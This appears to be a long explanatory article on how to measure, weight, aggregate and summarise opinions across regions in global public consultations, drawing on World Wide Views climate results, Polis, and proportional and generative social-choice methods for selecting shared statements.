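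People also differ in how they use a scale. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others prefer the ends of the scale to the middle. When these habits vary by region, they look like differences of opinion. Two regions may support a rule equally, but if people in one choose 7 on a seven-point scale and people in the other choose 5 or 6, a headline figure based only on 7s will show strong support in the first region and almost none in the second.

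The Stuttgart data may show acquiescence. Participants at one site agreed that relevant scientific input had been missing (6.01 on average) and also that they had enough information to make solid judgements (6.09). The evaluators suspect overconfidence, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern. Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, since the same people on average rejected the statement that climate change was not the most important topic.

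Many questions on the much-criticised ballot asked people to choose between policies, such as ending all exploration for fossil fuels, ending it only for coal, or continuing it. This format helps avoid acquiescence because it gives people who tend to agree no statement to agree with. Organisers who replace these lists with statements to accept or reject reduce the framing problem but make acquiescence more likely.

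### How to detect differences in answering

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented cases that every participant rates on the same scale as their own situation. Suppose organisers ask how safe the AI systems used in a participant's country are, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). They also describe two hospitals. In one, an AI system gets a dose wrong every week and nobody checks it. In the other, the system makes one such mistake a year and a nurse checks every dose. Two participants might answer like this:

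| Case rated | Participant in region A | Participant in region B |
|---|---|---|
| AI in own country | 4 | 3 |
| Hospital with weekly, unchecked mistakes | 3 | 1 |
| Hospital with rare mistakes and checks | 5 | 2 |
| Position of own country | Between the two hospitals | Safer than both |

The participant in region A seems to feel safer if we look only at the raw ratings. The order reverses when we compare each participant's rating with how they rated the hospitals, because the participant in region B is a much stricter judge. In a well-known application from the early 2000s, Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes.

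The method depends on everyone understanding the invented cases in the same way and judging them by the same standard they apply to their own situation. It also adds reading time, and it only works for ratings, so it can't help with a question such as who should pay for safety tests, which has no scale to correct.

Tests of measurement invariance use several statements about the same attitude. In the simplest version, the model for a person's answer to one statement is

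answer = τ + λθ + error

Here θ is the person's concern about AI accidents, λ is how closely answers to the statement track that concern, and τ is the expected answer when θ is zero. Researchers estimate λ and τ in each region and check whether they match. If the word for safety makes people in one region think of crime, their answers will track their concern about accidents less closely, so λ will be lower there. If τ is half a point higher in one region, people there will score half a point higher on that statement than equally concerned people elsewhere. Researchers can safely compare regional averages only when both λ and τ approximately match.

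The test cannot distinguish greater concern in a region from a tendency to agree a little more with every statement. Organisers can expose this tendency by wording some statements in the opposite direction, although the Stuttgart questionnaire suggests they should do so without a "no" that is easy to miss. The test also needs several statements per topic and usually a few hundred respondents per group, whereas a World Wide Views site had about 90 people and often a single question on each point. It is therefore better to run the test in a pilot survey in the main languages before the deliberation.

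These checks do not make the meetings themselves alike. After the 2015 event, participants' belief that climate change would reduce their children's quality of life rose by 0.55 points on the seven-point scale at one site and fell by 0.47 points at another, though both sites followed the same programme. The evaluators could not tell whether the difference came from culture or from the way the local team ran the day.

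### Remedies and what they cost

**Back-translation** is the usual check on wording. One translator puts the question into the local language, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the organisers compare the two versions. This requires a second translator for each language and would have caught a lost "no". It would probably miss the problem with "safety", because *seguridad* can come back as "safety" even if most readers thought of hackers. Organisers can find such cases by asking a few people in each language to explain the question in their own words. The 2015 organisers tested their questions with focus groups in four countries (Japan, the United States, France and Uganda), but the event took place in 76.

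**An open answer** lets people reject the listed options. The simplest form is a box marked "none of these", which would at least show how many people the options did not suit. The 2015 ballot had a single box for "don't know" and "do not wish to answer". On fossil fuel exploration, 15% of participants worldwide ticked it, more than on any other question, and nobody can tell how many of them were undecided and how many disliked the options. Space for a written answer would also let people give their reasons, but someone has to read them. If 5% of 10,000 participants wrote something on each of 29 questions, the organisers would have 14,500 texts in dozens of languages.

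**A common core with a local module** keeps the shared questions and adds a session that each site designs. Einsiedel recommends booklets with the same structure, and suggests giving local teams up to a week after the vote to explain it. Local pages in the booklet can still influence the common votes, so organisers who need strict comparisons should hand them out after those votes. The module also takes time from a crowded day. Its larger weakness is that no other region answers the local questions, so a site's distinctive concern may appear only in a national report unless the global organisers agree to publish it.

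**Agenda-setting by the regions** deals with that weakness. Each region nominates questions, and participants everywhere answer all of them. If a group of African sites had nominated a question on climate debts in 2015, Danes and Canadians would have had to take a position on it. This is the most expensive remedy, since every region has to hold a preparatory round months ahead and translators cannot start until it is over. Some of the questions may also have little to do with what negotiators are discussing. A regional majority could use its nominations to keep a local minority's concern off the ballot, so the regions would need a rule reserving a place for a question with strong support from a smaller group. The ballot could stay at 29 policy questions, with ten coming from the regions (two from each of five) and 19 from the organisers.

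## Adding up votes and ratings across regions

Once every region has answered the same questions, the organisers have a percentage from each region for each answer, and they usually want a single overall figure. They can combine the regional percentages in more than one defensible way, and their choice of method sometimes changes the verdict.

Three hypothetical regions discuss AI policy. North has 500 participants, East has 300 and South has 200. The regions with fewer participants have larger populations. North has 20% of the people in the three regions, East has 30% and South has 50%. All participants vote on three statements. Statement S is that rich countries should pay for AI safety tests in poor ones. Statement T is that companies may release new AI systems without government approval, and statement U is that chatbots must tell users they are not human.

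| Support for | North | East | South | Pooled | Equal regions | By population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement S | 30% | 40% | 90% | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| Statement T | 80% | 75% | 20% | 66.5% | 58% | 48.5% |
| Statement U | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each figure in the last three columns is a weighted average, which the organisers calculate by multiplying each region's percentage by its weight and adding up the results. Pooling weights each region by its share of participants, so S gets 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 45%. With population shares as weights, S gets 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 63%. This change in weights gives S a majority and removes T's, even though the votes are the same.

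The result depends mostly on South's weight. If North and East have equal weights, S has a majority whenever South's weight is above about 27%, and T has one only when South's weight is below about 48%. Organisers who set the weights after seeing the votes can therefore choose the winner, so they should announce the weights beforehand.

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest regional figures, so a statement with a majority in every region has a majority under any weighting. Organisers can identify these statements first, then debate weights only for statements that divide the regions.

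### The case for each weighting

Pooling treats all participants alike and requires no population figures or regional boundaries. Its weakness is that a region's number of participants often depends on money. In 2015, France held 14 of the 97 World Wide Views meetings, with French regional governments among the sponsors, and India held one. In a pooled total, France would have counted about 14 times as much as India.

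The organisers avoided this by giving countries equal weight. In an annex to the results, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation explains that it first averaged the meetings within each country, whatever their size, and then averaged the countries. France and India each counted for one seventy-sixth of the world total. The worldwide percentages from 2015, such as the 21% for past emissions, are therefore averages of country results, although the organisers describe them as shares of participants.

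Equal weighting suits a message to governments, because states negotiate as formal equals and a small state's consent is as necessary as a large one's. It also fits the deliberations, which each country held separately. However, it gave each resident of Saint Lucia roughly 7,000 times the weight of each resident of India. It also makes the result depend on how borders are drawn. If North split into two regions with the same opinions, support for S would fall from 53% to 47.5%, because the average would include North's 30% twice.

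Population weighting is the right choice for a claim about what most people want, since it gives every inhabitant the same weight regardless of how many people in their region took part. However, a few participants may have to represent many people. In the example, each participant from South counts for 2.5 people and each participant from North for 0.4. Unequal weights make the result less precise. A common approximation of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each participant's weight, and here it gives 613 instead of 1,000. Even if all three samples are random, the margin of error on T's 48.5% is about 3 percentage points, so the organisers couldn't tell whether a majority of the population supports T.

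If a real consultation weighted each country by its share of world population, China and India would together have more than a third of the weight. A fault at one of their sites, such as the misreading that may explain one site's score of 1.97 for validity in 2015, would then carry over into the global figure.

Sometimes the choice of how to weight countries hardly affects the result. The Danish Board of Technology reported that 91% of participants worldwide thought a Copenhagen deal was urgent in 2009, but it doesn't explain how it weighted countries. China had the lowest figure, 51%. If China had counted for a fifth of the total and the other countries had averaged 92%, the world figure would have been about 84%, still a large majority.

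Organisers can choose how to combine results based on the claim they want to publish. To report that "participants supported S", they should pool all responses. To report that "countries on average supported S", they should weight each country equally. The claim that "most people in these regions would support S" requires population weights and good samples.

### Counting regions instead of averaging them

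Organisers can also count the regions with a majority in favour. S has a majority only in South, so it fails by two regions to one, although it passes on both the equal-regions and population averages. The results differ because the count doesn't include the size of each majority, so South's 90% has the same effect as 51% would.

The count of regions in favour can contradict all three averages. Suppose a fourth statement gets 55% support in North, 55% in East and 10% in South. Two of the three regions are in favour, but overall support is 46% when responses are pooled, 40% when regions are weighted equally and 32.5% when they are weighted by population. A headline that "a majority of regions" backed the statement would be true but would hide that nine in ten people in South rejected it.

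Pollsters can summarise support across countries by reporting the median country, the one in the middle when countries are ranked by support. With an odd number of countries, the median is above 50% exactly when most countries have a majority. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This means that about 53% or more trusted the EU in at least 13 countries, but the median would be the same whether trust in the other 12 was 50% or 5%.

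Some political systems require two majorities. An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, and most EU laws need at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the rule here were a majority of the three regions and a majority of their population, S would fail the first test, T would fail the second, and only U would pass. A rule like this makes it hard to pass laws, but a consultation doesn't have to pass anything, so its organisers can report S and T as contested and say which regions disagreed.

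### When the majorities contradict each other

So far each statement has stood alone. Regions also reason from some statements to others, and then no choice of percentages may give a coherent result. Suppose the three regions agree that they should sign a treaty on AI if, and only if, the risk is serious and a treaty would work. Each region then votes as a bloc:

| | The risk is serious | A treaty would work | Therefore sign a treaty |
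|---|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | No | No |
| East | No | Yes | No |
| South | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of regions | Yes | Yes | No |

Each region is consistent, but the combined result accepts both reasons for a treaty and rejects the treaty itself. This problem, the discursive dilemma, began as a puzzle about courts with several judges, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. The message is to sign if the organisers go by the votes on the reasons, but not to sign if they go by the votes on the conclusion.

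A majority can even support every premise of a proposal that everyone rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They consider whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Two of the three say yes to each question, but each employee says no to a different one, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. Similarly, a global summary could show majority support for every premise of a treaty that every region rejects.

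List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only culprit. They look for a rule that turns individual judgments into a group judgment and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of views, provided each person's views are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** the rule treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same pattern of votes get the same verdict.

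No such rule can always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning they include everything they imply. The proof covers any group of two or more people voting on at least two separate propositions and their combination. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls the theorem the first of a long list, so a cleverer counting method is unlikely to solve the problem.

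Changing the regional weights doesn't help much either. As long as no region has half the weight, any two regions can outvote the third and the contradiction remains. Population weights would leave the treaty vote tied in this example, because South has exactly half the population. If South had more than half, the result would be coherent, but only because it would always match South's opinion.

Groups get around the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. They can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which requires agreement on what counts as a premise. They can also require a supermajority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* propositions. With three propositions the threshold is more than two-thirds, so the group in the example would endorse nothing, not even that the risk is serious. Discussion may also bring people's views into line. If the voters can stand in a row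 so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other, majority voting with an odd number of voters reproduces the views of the person in the middle and is therefore consistent. Finally, a group can let one person settle contradictions. An editor who drops one of three conflicting results from a summary is doing this, perhaps without realising it.

Similarly, a list of popular measures doesn't show how many people support all of them. In 2015, 63% wanted to do whatever was needed to keep warming below 2 degrees, 68% wanted a zero-emissions goal binding on all countries, and 71% wanted binding short-term national goals for all. These figures appear together under one key finding, but they guarantee only that at least 63 + 68 + 71 − 200 = 2% supported all three. The true overlap is probably much larger, since people who want strong action on one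 question tend to want it on others, but measuring it requires the individual ballots. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness about AI are almost equally common across 32 countries, and often the same people feel both, though someone who saw only the two percentages might picture two opposing camps.

Organisers can deal with this by asking about the conclusion as well as the reasons and publishing how many people accepted the whole chain.

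### The 2015 headlines and the countries behind them

The 2015 World Wide Views results show how much a headline figure can leave out even when the weighting is sensible. According to the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, 97% wanted the Paris agreement to include a long-term goal of zero emissions, and about two-thirds wanted it to bind every country. Chhetri and colleagues looked for national differences on this and other questions by re-analysing results from 25 countries: 11 less developed countries, eight in Western Europe, two in North America, and Brazil, South Africa, India and China. They left out small island states.

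For each country and answer, they compared the number of votes with the number they would expect if nationality made no difference. They then calculated the adjusted residual, the gap between the two numbers relative to the gap that chance would typically produce:

residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − country's share of participants) × (1 − answer's share of votes))

In the invented example, S has 45% support overall, so we would expect 225 supporters among North's 500 participants. North has only 150, which gives a residual of −9.5. South has 180 supporters instead of the expected 90, for a residual of +14.3. East's residual is −2.1. Chhetri and colleagues treated residuals beyond about ±3 as significant, a strict threshold because they tested 50 combinations at a time. By that standard, the residuals for North and South are significant, but East's is not.

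| Country | Answer more common than expected | Worldwide result in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No long-term goal of zero emissions | 97% wanted the goal |
| Cameroon and Myanmar | A goal binding only on developed and emerging nations | 17% chose this |
| Senegal | A voluntary goal for all nations | About 12% chose this |
| Niger | Climate change is a national priority but should not be | 89% thought it should be |

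The worldwide figures don't show any of these positions. Cameroon and Myanmar took a recognisable side in the dispute over which countries should have binding duties, and a negotiator would want to know that.

However, a large residual doesn't mean that most people in a country chose the answer. If 2% of all participants choose an answer, we would expect two people to choose it in a country with 100 participants, and eight would produce a residual of about 4. The result for Niger could therefore come from a handful of people. Chhetri and colleagues sometimes overlook this and exaggerate a region's dissent. They write that North American citizens "do not support" a global zero-emissions goal, but their model shows only that North Americans were more likely to reject it than people in less developed countries, with odds about 8.5 times as high. If 2% of people in less developed countries reject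 the goal, these odds would mean that about 15% do in North America.

The "North America" group also combines Americans and Canadians, who Chhetri and colleagues suspect disagreed about the goal. Neither group looks broadly sceptical about climate change, since 72% of Canadians and 59% of Americans wanted to stop new fossil fuel exploration altogether, compared with 45% of participants worldwide.

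The organisers' claim of "only minor differences" between developed and developing countries also depends on how they grouped the answers. In both groups, about nine in ten participants thought climate change should be a national priority. But that total combines criticism of the government, from participants who thought climate change was not yet a priority (59% in developed countries and 43% in developing countries), with approval, from those who thought it already was (31% and 46%). Similarly, 68% of participants in the least developed countries wanted their country to act even if others did not, compared with 86% in small island states. Both of these sets of countries consist mainly of developing countries, so averaging them hides the 18-point gap.

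### Delhi and Bangalore

National averages can hide disagreement in the same way. In Einsiedel's 2009 figures, 30% of participants in Delhi and 83% in Bangalore expressed strong concern about climate change. The average of the two is 56.5%, not far from the world figure of 62%. Reporting only that average would make India look like a typical country, even though neither meeting was close to it.

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 53 points, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points even with only 50 people at each site. But the two cities may not have disagreed this much, because different organisations ran the meetings, and differences in recruitment or translation could have contributed to the gap. Publishing the two figures separately, instead of a single national figure, shows readers the gap so they can ask what caused it.

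The choice of city would also have affected the global result, by an amount that depends on how countries are weighted. If India had held only one meeting, holding it in Bangalore instead of Delhi would have raised the average of 38 equally weighted countries by 1.4 points. If India had counted for 18% of the total, roughly its share of world population, the average would have risen by 9.5 points. India held only one meeting in 2015, so a similar gap between cities could not have been detected that year.

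### Are regions the right unit?

The Delhi and Bangalore cases suggest that opinions may differ more within countries than between them. If so, organisers may be wasting their effort on regional tables, and might do better to compare young and old people, or people who trust technology and people who don't.

We can test this by splitting the variance, a measure of how much individual answers differ. For a yes-or-no vote with overall support *p*, and support *pᵣ* in a region with weight *wᵣ*, the split is:

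*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *wᵣpᵣ*(1 − *pᵣ*) + Σ *wᵣ*(*pᵣ* − *p*)²

The left side is the total variance. The first sum on the right measures disagreement within regions, and the second measures disagreement between them. For statement S with pooled weights, 0.2475 = 0.195 + 0.0525, so 21% of the variance lies between regions, although support is 30% in North and 90% in South. That share is 24% for T and zero for U. The share can be small even when regions reach opposite verdicts. If two regions of equal size gave 40% and 60% support, it would be 4%.

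So ignoring regions can be a mistake even when most disagreement lies within them. The variance share measures how well we can guess a person's answer from where they live, not whether a policy has a majority in each place, which a national government will probably ask about.

Chhetri and colleagues' models allow a rough estimate, from real data, of the share of variance that lies between countries. Most of the models include a variance, σ², for the differences between countries that remain after accounting for other factors. In this kind of model, the share is σ² / (σ² + 3.29). It is about 3–5% for the three answers in favour of a zero-emissions goal, and about 21–22% for the answers that climate change is a priority and should be, or is not a priority but should be. These shares probably understate the differences between countries, because the models already account for some national characteristics,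 such as carbon taxes and the use of hydropower.

Even the small shares can matter. For the binding zero-emissions goal, σ² is 0.12. If support in an average country is two-thirds, it would be about 59% in a country one standard deviation below average and about 74% in a country one above. The difference is noticeable, but a majority supports the goal in both countries. For the answer that climate change is a priority and should be, σ² is 0.92, and the same calculation starting from 45% gives 24% and 68%. A reader could learn very little about any particular country from a single world figure for this answer.

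The second question probably divides countries more because participants were judging different governments. Countries also differ when pollsters ask people whether they trust their own government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* puts Indonesia at 76%, slightly below Singapore and far above the United States. Regional breakdowns are likely to matter most for questions like these.

The reason countries differ also matters. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, distinguishes two possible reasons. One public may contain more people who are optimistic about AI, or the same optimism may affect support more in one country than in another. If the first reason is enough to explain the difference, organisers can group optimists and pessimists across borders and lose little. If the second applies, a cross-border group would mix people who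 have similar attitudes but reach different conclusions from them.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes to AI in general follow the second pattern. *Conditional Values* (2026) fits separate models for 24 countries and compares the ten best predictors of people's views in each. Two countries' lists typically have about four predictors in common (the median overlap is 0.271, measured as shared predictors divided by all predictors on either list). Some of the mismatch may be noise, because the models predict well in some countries and barely better than guessing in others. A predictor is also not necessarily a person's reason for their view. Still, 65% support for statement U in every region wouldn't show that people everywhere supported it for the same reasons.

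Regional tables are therefore necessary but not enough. When regional figures are close, organisers should focus on other groupings. When the figures are far apart, organisers should publish both the regional split and the size of the minority within each region, such as the one person in ten in South who opposes S.

### What to publish

The basic document is a table with one row for each site and one column for each answer, including "don't know". It should also give the number of people who voted at each site. In the 2015 results, the organisers counted 9,378 participants at 97 meetings, or about 97 per meeting, but reported an average of 89. A list of attendance by site would show which figure is right.

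Next to the table, the organisers should state their weighting rule and give the totals under the main alternatives. This costs almost nothing once the site results are in a spreadsheet. They should also show how far the regions are apart. For the invented example, the extra columns would look like this:

| Statement | Regions with a majority | Range | Largest deviation from the average of the other regions |
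|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 of 3 | 30% to 90% | South, 55 points higher |
| T | 2 of 3 | 20% to 80% | South, 57.5 points lower |
| U | 3 of 3 | 65% everywhere | None |

It is better to compare a region with the other regions than with the overall average, because a region with a large weight pulls the average towards its own result. South's 90% is only 27 points above the population-weighted total for S because South makes up half of that total.

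With many sites, some will look exceptional by chance. If exactly half the people everywhere supported a statement, 97 random samples of 90 people would probably include one with support near 37% and another near 63%. Readers who saw only that range could mistake chance variation for real disagreement between regions. Organisers should therefore also report the standard deviation across sites, which depends less on the two most extreme ones, and compare it with the roughly 5 points that chance would produce in samples of this size. A site that stands out on one question may do so by chance, but if it stands out on several related questions, the difference is probably real.

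The most important numbers belong in the headline. For S, it could read, "Support averaged 53% across the three regions, ranging from 30% in North to 90% in South. It was 63% when weighted by population and 45% among all participants."

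## Selecting shared statements from many regions

Organisers who write a few dozen questions themselves can publish the results for every question. When participants write the statements, there may be hundreds, and most people rate only a few. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a 2015 online consultation on Uber in Taiwan submitted 197 comments but voted on only about 11 each.

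The organisers must then publish a short list. The simplest rule is to take the statements with the highest pooled support, but this can exclude a very large minority. Halpern and colleagues point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only statements from the first set will make the list. Bridging favours statements that every group supports, including groups that usually disagree. Proportional selection treats the list as a whole and gives each group that is large enough a statement it supports.

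### How Polis finds common ground

Polis is open-source software for online consultations. Taiwan's government has used it to prepare regulation, and the AI company Anthropic has used it to ask the public about chatbot behaviour. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software works.

Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. The software stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement and leaves out participants who voted fewer than seven times.

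Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many variables in a few, then turns each person's votes into a point on a two-dimensional map, so people who voted alike end up close together. K-means clustering divides the map into opinion groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people best.

For each group and statement, Polis calculates a smoothed agreement rate:

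rate = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The smoothing keeps a few votes from looking like certainty. If only two people in a group have voted and both agree, the group's agreement rate is 3/4, and if nobody has voted it is 1/2. Multiplying all the groups' rates gives the statement's group-informed consensus. Even one small group united against a statement can keep this score low, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that runs Polis.

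In the Uber consultation, Polis divided 1,238 participants into a group in favour of Uber and a group against it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted fair rules and compulsory liability insurance. A single question for or against Uber would not have shown this agreement.

Organisers can apply the same formula to regions instead of opinion groups. The table shows the results for three invented statements on AI policy: S (rich countries pay for safety tests in poor ones), T (companies may release systems without approval) and U (chatbots must say they are not human). The calculation omits the smoothing, which hardly matters with hundreds of votes per region.

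| Rule | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled support | 45% | 66.5% | 65% |
| Product of the three regional rates | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Lowest regional rate | 30% | 20% | 65% |
| Product if North and East form one group | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

T has the highest pooled support, but U ranks higher on the product because only 20% of South supports T. S comes last, although 90% of South supports it. If the organisers published only the top two statements, readers would not learn that S existed. Bridging finds common ground but does not preserve dissent, because a minority can keep other people's statements off the list but has no way to get its own onto it.

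The order of S and T also depends on how organisers score statements and define groups. Some organisers score each statement by its lowest approval in any group, which puts S ahead of T. Merging North and East, which have similar opinions, also puts S ahead.

Polis shows differences separately by listing each group's representative statements, which its members are much more likely to agree with than other participants. S has 90% support in South and 34% elsewhere, a ratio of about 2.7, so it would probably appear on South's list. This fits the developers' aim, in Polis' *Motivation*, to "make sure minority opinions were preserved". Organisers would leave out this dissent if they copied only the consensus list into their summary. Halpern and colleagues also object that the representative lists, though often interesting, do not guarantee fair representation.

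### What a proportional list guarantees

Choosing statements for a list is mathematically the same as electing a committee when voters can approve as many candidates as they like. Researchers who study such elections use a minimum standard called justified representation. If *n* participants vote and the list has *k* places, the standard requires that in every group of at least *n*/*k* participants who all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the list.

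With 1,000 participants and a list of five places, the threshold is 200 people. If a bloc of 200 approves only one statement, the list must include it. A bloc of 120 would need a list of at least nine places to have the same guarantee, because nine places lower the threshold to about 111. Organisers should decide how small a minority they want to protect before they fix the length of the list. They would need 50 places to protect a region with 2% of the participants.

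The guarantee covers any bloc, wherever its members live, so it can help people like the one in ten who opposed every carbon tax in 2015. But it is weak, because one satisfied member is enough to meet it. Since 65% of people in every region approve U, almost any large group includes someone who approves it, and a list with U on it could satisfy the standard without S. Halpern and colleagues had this problem with real data. Most of their datasets contained several statements that nearly everyone approved, which made even stronger standards trivial to meet, so they removed every statement with more than 60% support. In the three-region example, this would remove both U and T, even though most of South does not support T. Removing only statements with high support in every region would be safer.

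Extended justified representation is stricter than justified representation. If a group is large enough to merit several places on the list and agrees on that many statements, at least one member must approve that many of the statements listed. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 60 people approve ten statements, 40 people approve ten others, and the list has ten places. Choosing by popularity gives all ten places to the majority. Nine statements for the majority and one for the minority would satisfy justified representation, but the extended version requires six and four.

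*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced balanced justified representation, which divides the participants equally among the statements on the list. With five statements, each would stand for 200 of the 1,000 people. The standard rules out any case where 200 people all rate the same possible statement above some level but are all matched with statements they rate below it. Two popular statements can no longer cover everyone, and readers can take the list as a rough map of opinion, with three of the five statements standing for about 60% of people.

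### Tests on real votes

Revel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the basic standard on ten questions about campus protests. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 participants each on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. For each question, they chose the eight comments with the highest bridging scores. A comment's score was its approval among left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning participants, whichever was lowest.

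These lists satisfied justified representation on only five of the ten questions, and on average 15% of participants approved none of the eight comments. When the researchers required justified representation, that share fell to 4%, while the average bridging score fell by only about 6%. In theory, the requirement could reduce the score of an eight-comment list to an eighth of its original value. The loss was small here because one or two well-chosen comments were enough to meet the standard. This helps organisers who want common ground as well as representation, but it also confirms that the standard is weak.

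*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared more rules on similar data and found that none came first on every measure. On the most divisive questions, and with very short lists, the proportional rules left the fewest people without a statement they approved. Bridging did better than popularity but usually worse than the proportional rules. On longer lists, a rule that simply maximised variety sometimes beat the proportional rules.

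Remesh predicted most of the votes used in both studies, although Hafid and colleagues got similar results with complete votes from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. Neither study tested differences between countries.

Organisers may not always have to choose between bridging and representation. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring bridging without groups, by counting the pairs of voters who both approve the same selected option. It showed that in the worst case this goal conflicts with representation. But *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) examined 338 real votes on local spending projects, and in most of them some selection achieved both the highest possible number of connected pairs and the highest possible number of voters who approved at least one selected project. Standard voting rules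 often missed these selections.

### When most votes are missing

All these rules assume that organisers know which statements each person approves, but in practice they know only a small fraction of those approvals. Halpern and colleagues prove that if organisers decide in advance who votes on which statements, the number of participants they need to guarantee justified representation can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements could then require about 2,000 times as many participants.

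One solution is to show each new participant the statements that look promising given the votes so far. The number of participants needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. In simulations on 13 Polis datasets, with 20 votes per participant, the best version of this method passed a strict test of extended justified representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements passed in 62% of cases, even with access to all the votes.

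The researchers also combined votes from two Reddit forums at opposite ends of American politics. When they chose the ten most popular comments, about a quarter of voters approved of one or none of them. When they used a proportional rule with complete votes, fewer than 10% of voters did.

Adaptive voting lets early participants influence what later ones see. If European sites vote on Monday and Asian sites on Tuesday, the European votes will help decide which statements the Asian participants rate. Having all regions vote over the same period would reduce this influence. Statements that arrive late may also get too few votes, which a submission deadline before voting begins would solve.

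Polis has a similar difficulty. When selecting the next statement to show, it gives a statement with 30% agreement a quarter of the weight of one with 60%, other things being equal. It partly offsets this by giving extra weight to new and divisive statements. Organisers could also reserve some of each person's votes for randomly chosen statements from every region.

The way organisers treat missing votes also affects how representative a list appears. In the 18 Polis datasets examined in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), 56% of the votes cast were approvals. Extrapolating from these would have made it trivial to find a list that seemed to represent almost everyone, so the researchers counted missing votes as disapproval. Organisers can also assess a list without guessing the missing votes. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*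 (2021) shows that a computer can efficiently check whether a list satisfies justified representation whatever those votes would have been.

### Statements that nobody submitted

Sometimes no participant has written the statement that would best represent a group. Generative social choice, the approach of Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to write a statement that a given group would rate highly, and to predict how a participant would rate a given statement.

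With 100 participants and five places on the list, the procedure looks for a statement and a group of 20 people, chosen so that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model did both tasks perfectly, the list would satisfy balanced justified representation, even when the alternatives include every statement anyone could have written.

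Because the model is not perfect, the researchers ran a trial on abortion policy in August 2024 and added it to a later version of the paper. One hundred US residents described their views, from which the procedure produced five statements. Another 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of this second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

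The comparison list did almost as well, with 78 people choosing one of the top two ratings. The researchers had made it by giving the model all the responses in a single prompt and asking for five statements. The procedure did better on another check, which looked for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other list. The largest group had five people when the procedure's list was checked and nine when the simple one was, both well below the 20 needed to violate the standard. The trial therefore supports the method but doesn't show that it is much better than a single prompt. It also doesn't show how well the model would predict the opinions of people in regions and languages that are rare in its training data.

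For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the generated ones. Organisers would adopt the list only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no large group that the list left unrepresented.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's 2025 sequel, which keeps the main title *Generative Social Choice*, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Groups get words in proportion to their size, so a small minority can still have a short statement. In a 300-word summary for 1,000 people, a bloc of 120 has a claim to 36 words, enough for a sentence, but it would have no guaranteed place on a list of five statements. The method outperformed four alternatives on three sets of drug reviews and a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but a language model did the scoring and no participant has confirmed the result.

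Other successors look for a single statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies fairness criteria as a language model chooses each word or part of a word. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements and uses a voting rule to choose one. It defines common ground using the proportional veto core, which gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. Roughly, a fifth of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than four-fifths of the possible alternatives to it. In group-informed consensus, by contrast, a group of 20 people has as much influence as a group of 500.

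### Regions or opinion groups

Organisers who use bridging must decide which groups to bridge. Regions are easy to explain, and organisers know them before the vote. They are also the natural choice for a message to governments, which will ask what their own people thought. But regional scores can't reveal a minority that is spread thinly across many countries.

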